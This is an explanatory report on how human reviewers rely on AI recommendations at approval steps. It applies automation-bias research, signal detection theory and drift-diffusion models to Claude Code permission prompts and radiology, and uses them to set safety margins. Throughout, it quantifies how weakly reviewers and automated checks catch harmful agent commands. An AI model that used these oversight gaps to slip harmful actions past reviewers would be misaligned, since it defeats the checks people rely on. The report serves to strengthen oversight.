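# Modelling human reliance on AI recommendations to set safety margins for human approval

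## The approval step, the reviewer and the safety margin

At an approval step, an AI system's proposed action or judgment takes effect only if a person, called the reviewer, accepts it. Organisations put approval steps where a mistake would be harmful or hard to undo, such as before a program deletes data or before a diagnosis enters a patient's record. The protection this gives depends on how often the reviewer stops a proposal that should not go ahead. Psychologists and engineers have studied people in this position for decades, first in control rooms and cockpits and more recently in hospitals and software teams. A designer can use their findings to quantify the protection and compare it with the harm the organisation is willing to tolerate.

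### Two approval steps

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the developer for approval by default before running a command or modifying a file. The developer reads the command and allows or refuses it. Most commands are routine, but a few could wipe a live database or publish confidential code. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, often in the middle of other work.

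Anthropic has since changed that default on most of its subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An automated check now reviews each action, partly because human reviewers in a company test caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Claude Code returns to manual approval once the check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

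The second instance comes from medicine. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on twenty brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI product and once without. The AI had wrongly marked at least one aneurysm on half of the scans. The radiologist accepts the AI's finding implicitly, by reporting an aneurysm or ordering a further scan, and rejects it by calling the artery normal.

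The wrong marks affected the trainees much more than the most experienced readers. The three trainees were certain that the wrongly marked spots were normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with its marks. The three most experienced neuroradiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both times. Three readers per group is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the strength of an approval step depends on who does the reviewing.

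### The four outcomes of a review

A request is any proposed action or recommendation that reaches a reviewer. It is harmful if the reviewer ought to reject it, whether it comes from an honest error, a misunderstanding or an attack, and acceptable otherwise. Since the reviewer either approves or rejects each request, every review has one of four outcomes.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
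|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Catch | Miss |
| **Acceptable request** | False alarm | Correct approval |

Three rates describe the whole process. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer or another check stops. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful.

Medical papers use some of the same words differently. When the AI marks an aneurysm on a healthy artery, doctors call the mark a false positive. In this report, that mark is a harmful request, and a radiologist who dismisses it makes a catch. A radiologist who dismisses a correct mark raises a false alarm, even though the clinical result is a missed aneurysm.

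The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of the catch rate. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. That may be right, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it, because a flawless reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were harmful. Anthropic also reports that the same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. This contrast is stronger evidence of reflexive approval, though people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. Measuring the catch rate requires showing reviewers requests already known to be harmful and counting how many they stop.

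### Reliance and automation bias

Reliance means acting on the AI's recommendation. Over-reliance is acting on a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. An approval step needs a reviewer who can tell right recommendations from wrong ones and act accordingly, which researchers call appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found that the field had not settled on common measures. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so this literature provides much less evidence about professional reviewers.

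Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation, or on the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it.

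Skitka's group measured reliance on an automated aid in a simulated cockpit. Eighty students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had the aid, which announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

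The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain the result. Over all 100 events, students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 and the others to about 84. The aid improved their overall score, but they were still poor at catching its mistakes. Similarly, in the study by Kim and colleagues, radiologists found 97% of real aneurysms with the AI and 88% without it, but its false marks swayed the trainees. An organisation that tracks only overall accuracy would record a success in both cases without learning how well its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.

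Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so Skitka's exact figures should not be applied to a hospital or a software team. But professionals make both errors too. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggested scores for breast X-rays, some of them deliberately wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the share of X-rays that very experienced readers scored correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These are commission errors, and unlike in the aneurysm study, long experience did not protect readers from them. The suggestions came from a simulated product, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the experiment measures how readers respond to supposed AI advice, not how any real product performs.

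*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of omission errors. For cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%.

Omission errors limit what any approval step can do. A reviewer can reject a bad command that appears on the screen, but has nothing to reject if the agent never mentions that a backup failed. The AI's silence counts as a recommendation only when the reviewer is able and required to check for problems the AI didn't report, as a radiologist is when reading the unmarked parts of a scan.

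### How the idea developed

The problem is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described industrial plants where computers ran the process and operators stood by in case of trouble. Engineers had installed the computers because the computers did the job better than the operators, and had then asked the operators to check that it was being done well. Bainbridge gave two reasons to expect this to fail. The first was that, in vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a written log did not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

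The second reason was that a person cannot verify a computer's decision as it happens if the computer decides faster and takes more factors into account. The person can only judge whether the decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and saw one way to ease it, which was to have the computer make decisions using methods and at a pace the operator can follow.

An approval prompt partly solves the first problem because it interrupts the reviewer and requires an answer. But it cannot make the reviewer think about the answer, and a developer may click "approve" much as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs. The severity of the second problem depends on the request. A developer can read a one-line delete command and see what it will do, but nobody can do that in a few seconds with a script of several hundred lines.

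Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They observed that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, often because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the real danger is. They also described automation "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without properly considering how this affects human performance, and the operator's role becomes a by-product. An approval prompt fits that description well if it is added to a finished agent without considering how many prompts a person can read in a day.

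Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, then separated trust from reliance, which is behaviour. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, lack of time and self-confidence also affect reliance. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It can also be more or less specific. For example, a reviewer might rightly trust an agent to search files but distrust it with passwords. The designer of an approval step therefore cannot use a survey of how much reviewers trust the AI in place of a test of what they approve. Raees and Papangelis reach the same conclusion from the recent experiments.

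Until 2010 researchers mostly studied automation bias separately from complacency, meaning lax monitoring of a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brought the two together and treated attention as central to both. It found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Skitka's students, who had a joystick to manage, were in that situation, and so is a developer whose agent interrupts with a prompt. Eye movements in the mammography study that AuntMinnie reported also suggest a role for attention, because readers looked less often and more briefly when the AI had failed to flag a cancer. If attention is the cause, telling reviewers to be more sceptical will achieve little unless they also have the time and a reason to look.

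### Residual harm and the safety margin

The residual harm rate is the number of harmful requests per year that pass every check. For a single approval step it follows from three quantities:

residual harm rate = requests per year × base rate × (1 − catch rate)

The product of the first two terms is the number of harmful requests that arrive in a year. The last term is the share the reviewer misses. If 50 harmful requests arrive and the reviewer catches 80% of them, 10 get through.

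People can make two mistakes when applying the formula. One is to forget the actions that no reviewer sees. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Human review has a catch rate of zero for unreviewed actions, so any harm they cause adds to the total in full. The other mistake is to treat the three quantities as independent. If reviewers become less vigilant when problems are rare, an improvement to the AI that lowers the base rate may also lower the catch rate, which would offset some of the expected gain. More requests can also lower the catch rate by tiring the reviewer.

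The safety margin compares the result with what the organisation can accept:

safety margin = tolerable harm rate ÷ cautious upper estimate of the residual harm rate

The margin must be at least 1. An organisation that tolerates two harmful actions a year and cannot rule out eight has a margin of 0.25, and its approval step is not good enough. The definition uses a cautious upper estimate because nobody knows a catch rate exactly. A reviewer who stops nine test requests out of ten might have a true catch rate well below 90%, and the margin must be at least 1 even then. Whoever is accountable for the harm should set the tolerable rate before seeing the calculation.

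If a software team's coding agent makes 2,000 requests a week, or 104,000 a year, and one in 1,000 is harmful, it makes 104 harmful requests a year. If the team will tolerate one harmful action a year, its reviewers would need to catch about 99% of the harmful requests.

To find out whether it can come near that figure, the team should start by modelling what makes the reviewer more or less likely to catch an error. It can then estimate the catch rate, first from published studies and later from tests on its own staff. The team can use this estimate to choose which actions to send to a person and to calculate the resulting margin. If the margin is below 1, the team can try to raise it by changing the prompt, the reviewer's task or the team around the reviewer, and then measure again.

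## Modelling one decision: the reviewer and the AI as two imperfect detectors

A reviewer has to decide under uncertainty, because a command can look routine when it is harmful or alarming when it is acceptable. Signal detection theory describes such decisions with two numbers, one for how well a person can tell harmful commands from acceptable ones and one for how much evidence of harm the person needs before rejecting a command. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

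### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each request is. Harmful requests usually look more suspicious than acceptable ones, but some look innocent, and a legitimate clean-up script that deletes thousands of files may look suspicious. If we plot how often each level of suspicion occurs for acceptable requests and for harmful ones, we get two overlapping bell curves.

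Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer rejects, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the reviewer needs strong evidence before rejecting, and a negative c means that weak evidence is enough. Both follow from the two rates that a test can measure:

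d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who catches 84% of harmful requests and wrongly rejects 16% of acceptable ones therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.

A catch rate alone is not enough to calculate either number. The human reviewers in Anthropic's test caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they had also rejected 13.6% of the acceptable commands, their d′ would be zero and their review worthless. If they had wrongly rejected only one acceptable command in 1,000, their d′ would be about 2, meaning they could distinguish dangerous commands fairly well but rarely rejected anything. Reviewers would need better information or more skill in the first case, and a reason to reject more often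 in the second. A test of reviewers should therefore include acceptable requests as well as harmful ones.

These formulas assume that the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. This is a simplification, especially if some harmful requests are blatant and others are well hidden.

### Where an ideal reviewer would set the criterion

Rejecting a request makes sense when the expected cost of approving it is higher than the expected cost of rejecting it. The first is the probability that the request is harmful times the cost of a miss. The second is the probability that it is acceptable times the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging this comparison gives the ideal threshold, β*:

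β* = (1 − p)/p × (cost of false alarm ÷ cost of miss)

Here p is the base rate. The reviewer should reject when the evidence is more than β* times as likely to come from a harmful request as from an acceptable one. This version gives correct decisions a value of zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, has a fuller version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. It treats over-reliance as using a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as using one too strict.

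*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2021) gives the ideal criterion, c, as the natural logarithm of β* divided by d′. For a reviewer with d′ = 2 and a base rate of one harmful request in 1,000, β* is 999 and the ideal c is 3.45 if both errors are equally bad. With that criterion, the reviewer catches 0.7% of harmful requests. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, β* ≈ 1 and the ideal c ≈ 0, so the same reviewer catches 84% of harmful requests and wrongly rejects 16% of harmless ones.

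The table applies this to the software team described earlier, whose agent makes 104,000 requests a year, 104 of them harmful. The reviewer has d′ = 2 in every row and makes ideal decisions given the costs.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Harmful requests missed per year | Acceptable requests rejected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 103 | fewer than 1 |
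| 15 | 14% | 0.1% | 90 | about 100 |
| 100 | 44% | 1.6% | 58 | about 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 16% | 16 | about 16,500 |
| 14,000 | 99% | 63% | 1 | about 65,000 |

The reviewer in the first row approves all but about one of the year's requests. They read every request and make the best possible decision for someone who considers both errors equally bad, but an auditor would probably conclude that they were clicking without reading. Near-total approval can therefore result from incentives as well as carelessness.

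Incentives at a real approval step often favour approval. A developer who rejects a good command loses time immediately, while most of the harm from a wiped database falls on the company. A developer for whom a miss is only 15 times as bad as a false alarm should catch about 14% of harmful requests, close to the figure in Anthropic's test. An organisation could therefore get the same result from attentive staff if it leaves them to absorb every delay, although the match does not show why Anthropic's reviewers missed so many harmful requests.

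Changing the incentives would help only up to a point, because it moves the reviewer's criterion, which reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Only higher sensitivity reduces both. The team wanted to miss no more than one harmful request a year, and a reviewer with d′ = 2 would have to reject nearly two-thirds of acceptable requests to meet that target. To catch 99% of harmful requests while wrongly rejecting only 1% of acceptable ones, a reviewer would need a d′ of about 4.7.

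Real people also don't move their criterion as far as the formula prescribes. Meyer and Kuchar list experiments going back to the 1960s, in tasks from factory inspection to reading dental X-rays, in which people adjusted too little to base rates and the consequences of errors. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta". When harm is rare and both errors are equally bad, it should make people reject more often than the ideal reviewer, though experiments still find that people catch a smaller share of harmful cases as those cases become rarer. In *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, an aid that combined the evidence with the base rates moved people's criteria towards the ideal.

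### Adding the AI's verdict

So far the reviewer has worked alone, but at many approval steps an AI also gives a verdict on each case, such as a mark on a scan or a warning from an automated check on an agent's commands. The agent's decision to propose a command is a weaker kind of verdict. Every request comes with it, so it cannot help the reviewer tell requests apart, and the base rate already reflects it.

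Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed control rooms, cockpits and automated factories where a machine monitors a process and alerts a person, who examines the data and confirms or overrules the alert. They modelled the machine and the person as two detectors receiving noisy and partly overlapping information. They found that the pair does not perform best at the alarm threshold that is best for the machine alone, which is the one designers usually choose. The pair's performance depends heavily on how the person responds to alerts, which in turn depends on the person's workload.

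For example, suppose the software team's automated check has d′ = 2 and flags 84% of harmful requests and 16% of acceptable ones. It would flag about 320 requests a week, of which only one in 190 would be harmful. If the team raised the threshold until the check flagged 1% of acceptable requests, it would flag about 21 requests a week, of which one in 28 would be harmful. A reviewer could study 21 requests properly, but the check would now miss 63% of harmful requests. We can't tell which threshold is better until we know what the reviewer will do with the flagged and unflagged requests.

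Researchers disagree about whether an alarm should be set to miss fewer threats at the expense of more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, read Sorkin and Woods as showing that an alerted person outperforms an unaided one only when the machine's false alarm rate is fairly low. But Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments supported a more sensitive alarm. Student pilots kept a cursor on a target while an imperfect alert warned them of approaching aircraft. When the alert gave four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied with it less, yet they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked the target better. But about half the aircraft in the experiments were real threats. If only one case in 1,000 were a real threat, a sensitive alarm would produce far more false alarms for each real threat,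 so this result only weakly supports using sensitive alarms at an approval step.

The standard account of how a person should use such a verdict is the contingent cutoff model, which Robinson and Sorkin published in 1985. The AI gives its verdict first, and the reviewer then chooses a criterion to suit it. After a flag, the request is more likely to be harmful, so less evidence is needed to reject it. Without a flag, the reviewer should require more. The ideal criterion comes from the same formula for β*, with the probability of harm given the verdict in place of the base rate. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment, gives the catch rate of the pair:

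pair's catch rate = check's catch rate × reviewer's catch rate after a flag + (1 − check's catch rate) × reviewer's catch rate without a flag

The pair's false alarm rate has the same form, using the check's false alarm rate and the reviewer's false alarm rates after each verdict.

Suppose the reviewer and the check both have d′ = 2, the check uses its original threshold, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. After a flag, the probability of harm rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 190, and the reviewer's ideal criterion falls from 0 to −0.83. Without a flag, the probability falls to about one in 5,300 and the criterion rises to 0.83. The reviewer then catches 97% of flagged harmful requests and 57% of unflagged ones. Together, the reviewer and the check catch 90% of harmful requests and wrongly reject 10% of harmless ones, compared with 84% and 16% for either alone, so the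 team would miss about 10 harmful requests a year instead of 16.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer and the check make independent mistakes. If the same well-disguised command fools both, the gain is smaller.

### What people do with a good aid

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) tested how close people come to this ideal. Across three experiments, 113 participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. In half of the main trials, participants first saw the answer of an automated aid, which they knew was right 93% of the time.

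In the first experiment, the aid raised the share of orange images that participants correctly identified from 82% to 90%, and lowered the share of blue images they wrongly called orange from 14% to 10%. The aid alone would have scored 93% and 7%, so participants would have done even better by copying it every time.

Bartlett and McCarley then calculated the d′ that each participant would have reached under seven rules for combining two judgments. The last column shows how far each rule's predicted d′ was above or below participants' actual d′, averaged over the three experiments.

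| Rule for combining the judgments | Predicted minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Average both sets of evidence, giving more weight to the better detector | +1.00 |
| Average both sets of evidence with equal weight | +0.92 |
| Move the criterion ideally after each verdict (contingent cutoff) | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Let whichever is more accurate decide every case | +0.29 |
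| When they disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| When they disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

People did better than the coin-toss rule but worse than five of the other rules. Neither awarding points for correct answers nor giving a number for the strength of the aid's evidence clearly helped, and participants seem to have ignored the number. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) also presented the aid's judgment as confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and people used it inefficiently in every format. The problem also appears in tasks that don't use coloured dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people searched X-ray images for knives with a 93% reliable aid, and the coin-toss rule came closest to their performance.

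This may be partly because people move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. In the dot task, they moved it by about 0.54 after one verdict and 0.60 after the other, when the ideal shift was 1.19. But the data fitted another explanation equally well, in which people sometimes defer to the aid instead of using their own judgment. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first explanation because they found it more plausible.

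Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, ran two experiments that varied task difficulty to separate these explanations. The best fit was a mixture, in which people use a contingent cutoff on some trials and defer on others. In an approval step, a reviewer who defers on some requests catches none of the AI's mistakes on them, however good their judgment is.

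The gap between actual and ideal performance also depends on the quality of the aid. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. Only the two better aids improved people's judgments. Yet people came closest to ideal use with the 60% aid, because the ideal is to give an almost random aid very little weight. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty with 127 participants. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which help was most valuable.

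### When the pair does worse than one of its members

Even ideal use of a yes-or-no aid adds little unless the person and the aid are about equally good. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the highest d′ that a pair can reach when their information is independent:

best d′ of the pair ≈ √(d′ of person² + d′ of aid² − 0.3 × d′ of person × d′ of aid)

If a person and an aid each have a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is 0.5, they reach 1.08. If it is 2, they reach 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing to detection.

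Because there is so little to gain, a small mistake in how much weight the person gives the aid can make the pair less accurate than its better member alone. An aid much weaker than the person lowers accuracy if the person trusts it too much. Suppose a reviewer with d′ = 2, who would catch 84% of harmful requests alone, is given a worthless check that flags half of all requests at random. If the reviewer shifts the criterion by 0.6 toward agreeing with each verdict, about as far as people did in the dot task, the catch rate falls to 80% and the false alarm rate rises from 16% to 20%. The reviewer's effective d′ drops to about 1.7.

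People respond even to worthless aids. Meyer and Kuchar describe experiments on a simulated production line in which participants kept reacting to a warning light that had no connection to the state of the machine. According to Wickens and Colcombe, when an aid's reliability is below about 75%, people may keep depending on it when they would do better to ignore it.

If the aid is much more accurate than the person, the person makes the combined decisions less accurate by overruling it too often, as happened in the dot task. Adding a human approval step to a highly accurate system may therefore reduce overall accuracy. An organisation may still have good reasons to keep the step, such as legal responsibility or the much greater harm that some errors cause.

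### Too little reliance or too much?

These experiments mostly found that people use good aids too little. The students in Skitka's cockpit study and the radiologists in the mammography studies seem to have relied on theirs too much, since they followed wrong advice and missed what the AI missed, but both findings can be true.

One reason is that people adjust too little to the quality of an aid, just as they do to base rates. Meyer and Kuchar conclude from the experiments that people give too much weight to bad aids and too little to good ones. The person's own ability matters too. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AIs. Overall, they failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But one strong team relied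 on the AIs too little and one weak team too much. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time.

The other reason is that "over-reliance" can mean either following the AI too often or following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that researchers confuse the two. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI. They then score an ideal decision-maker who has the same information as the person, first when free to choose how often to side with the AI and then when required to side with it as often as the person did. The difference between these two scores is the reliance loss, caused by following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between the second score and the person's own is the discrimination loss,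 caused by following the AI in the wrong cases. Both losses are expressed as fractions of what the ideal decision-maker gains over always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.

Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree about 100 requests, and the AI is right about 60 of them. The reviewer sides with the AI 65 times, and the AI is right in 45 of those cases. In the other 35, the reviewer keeps their own answer and is right 20 times. The final decision is therefore correct in 65 of the 100 cases. A reviewer with perfect information would get all 100 right, or 95 if they had to side with the AI 65 times. So only 5 of the 35 errors come from siding with the AI too often, and the other 30 come from siding with it in the wrong cases.

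This reviewer accepted half of the AI's wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance, and rejected a quarter of its correct advice, which looks like under-reliance. Researchers could report either finding from the same data. Both errors arise mainly because the reviewer can't reliably tell good advice from bad, so asking the reviewer to be more trusting or more sceptical would barely help.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did side with it more often than was ideal, but this caused very little loss, and most of their loss came from poor discrimination. The details differed in an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews.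 The AI was so much better than the people that always following it would have beaten almost all their results. People who were told how accurate the AI was had a smaller discrimination loss than people who were shown a heatmap of its reasons, but a similar reliance loss.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. If correct advice is the signal to detect, these averages imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a clear tendency to reject advice.

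Some of this stubbornness may arise because people answered before they saw the AI's advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people in this position may become anchored to their own answer. At an approval prompt, the developer sees the agent's proposal first, so has no earlier answer to defend. The high rejection rate of wrong advice in these datasets is therefore a poor guide to a developer's catch rate.

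Improving reliance scores does not necessarily help reviewers catch more of the AI's mistakes either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Giving them more detailed advice and explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%. The improvement came from people accepting correct advice more often, and they did not correct detectably more of the AI's mistakes. An approval step exists to stop those mistakes, so this improvement would not have made it more protective.

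Most of these experiments also count every error equally, which affects what "too little reliance" means. Suppose a person with d′ = 2 makes 1,000 judgments in the dot task, with an aid that is wrong 70 times. The contingent cutoff model implies that the small criterion shifts people actually made would catch about 47 of the aid's mistakes and wrongly overrule it about 54 times. The ideal shifts would catch only 30 mistakes, with 13 wrong overrulings, so they would produce fewer errors overall but let more of the aid's mistakes through. If letting a mistake through is more than about 2.4 times as bad as wrongly overruling the aid, the people who used it "too little" made the better decisions.

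## Adding response time: how long a reviewer gathers evidence

A reviewer builds up an impression of a request while reading and decides when to stop. Signal detection theory treats that impression as if it arrived all at once. If one developer approves a dangerous command after one second and another approves it after thirty, the theory counts both as misses. But the first may have barely looked, while the second may have looked and found nothing useful in the prompt. Evidence accumulation models use response times to distinguish these cases.

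### The drift-diffusion model

The best known of these models is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed in the 1970s for quick choices between two options. The model can represent an approval step as a marker on a line that runs from 0, where the reviewer rejects the request, to a, where the reviewer approves it.

1. The marker begins at a starting point, z. If z is halfway along the line, the reviewer has no leaning before reading. If it is closer to a, the reviewer already leans towards approval.
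2. Each detail the reviewer takes in moves the marker. The details of a harmful request point towards "reject" on average, and the drift rate, v, is the average speed at which they move the marker that way. Some details mislead, such as a folder named "temp" that holds the only copy of a database, so the marker also wobbles at random.
3. The reviewer decides when the marker reaches either end. The length of the line, a, therefore represents how much evidence the reviewer requires.
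4. The response time is the time the marker took plus a non-decision time, which covers noticing the prompt and clicking the button. Non-decision time makes the response slower without affecting the choice.

*From DDMs to DNNs* (Gopnarayan, Aru and Gluth, 2023) describes the starting point as a measure of bias and the distance between the ends as a measure of caution. It also points out that the time a decision takes can reveal more about a person's preferences than the decision alone, because people usually decide quickly when the choice seems easy.

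Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas for how often the marker reaches the wrong end and how long it takes. With the random wobble set to 1, and with the ends labelled as above, they become:

chance of approving a harmful request = (e^(2vz) − 1) ÷ (e^(2va) − 1)

mean decision time = (z − a × chance of approving) ÷ v

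The second formula is distance divided by speed. The marker starts at z, and its average finishing point is a multiplied by the chance of approving. It covers the difference at an average speed of v.

Suppose v = 1, a = 2 and z = 1, so the reviewer starts with no leaning. The chance of approving a harmful request is (e² − 1) ÷ (e⁴ − 1), or 6.39 ÷ 53.6, which is about 12%. The mean decision time is (1 − 2 × 0.12) ÷ 1, or about 0.76 units. The time unit is arbitrary, but fitting the model to real response times converts it into seconds.

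### Three forms of over-trust

A reviewer who trusts the AI too much could start nearer "approve", require less evidence before deciding, or read in a way that yields less information. The table shows how each of these changes affects the example. The false alarm rates assume that acceptable requests move the marker towards "approve" as fast as harmful ones move it towards "reject". The times are averages for harmful requests.

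| Reviewer | v | a | z | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Time, all decisions | Time, wrong approvals | Time, correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12% | 12% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Starts nearer "approve" | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 44% | 2% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| Requires less evidence | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 27% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Reads less informatively | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 40% | 40% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

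Error counts are enough to identify the reviewer who starts nearer "approve", provided the test includes acceptable requests. This reviewer misses many harmful requests but raises few false alarms, which signal detection theory would describe as a high criterion. The other two reviewers make both errors more often, which it would describe as low sensitivity, and error counts cannot show which of their two problems a reviewer has. A reviewer with v = 1 and a = 0.4 who starts halfway would miss 40% of harmful requests and wrongly reject 40% of acceptable ones, like the reviewer in the last row. But this reviewer would take 0.04 time units per decision, while the one in the last row would take 0.99, about 25 times as long.

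The two reviewers need different help. The hasty one could catch more by reading longer. The other already reads longer than the reviewer in the original example, and would gain more from a prompt that made the danger easier to see.

A head start towards approval can still be hard to detect from the overall mean response time. In the table, it lowers the mean for harmful requests only from 0.76 to 0.72, because approvals become faster and rejections slower. The effect is clearer when the times are split by decision, since wrong approvals take a third as long as correct rejections. It would also be clear in everyday work, where nearly all requests are acceptable, because the mean time for acceptable requests would fall from 0.76 to 0.35.

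Even so, the speed of a single approval doesn't show whether it was correct. In this model, a reviewer who begins at the nearer starting point takes 0.34 units on average to approve a request, whether it is harmful or acceptable. Fast approvals can still reveal a reviewer's habits.

A head start towards "approve" can be reasonable when harmful requests are rare, just as a high criterion was for the ideal reviewer in the previous section. It counts as over-trust only if the starting point is too close to "approve" given the base rate and the harm a miss would cause.

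### What the model finds when people judge AI advice

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the two experiments closest to an approval step. Each had 46 participants, who looked at X-rays of limbs with a verdict of "fractured" or "not fractured" and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The verdicts supposedly came from an AI in one half of each experiment and from people in the other half. More than a third of the verdicts were wrong. Participants agreed with 26% of the wrong verdicts in the first experiment and 22% in the second.

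Van Maanen and colleagues fitted a related model in which evidence for "agree" and "disagree" accumulates separately until one reaches a threshold. Participants required slightly more evidence when the verdict came from an AI, and took 90 milliseconds longer in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds longer in the second. A head start for "agree" had an effect 5 to 30 times as large as this extra caution.

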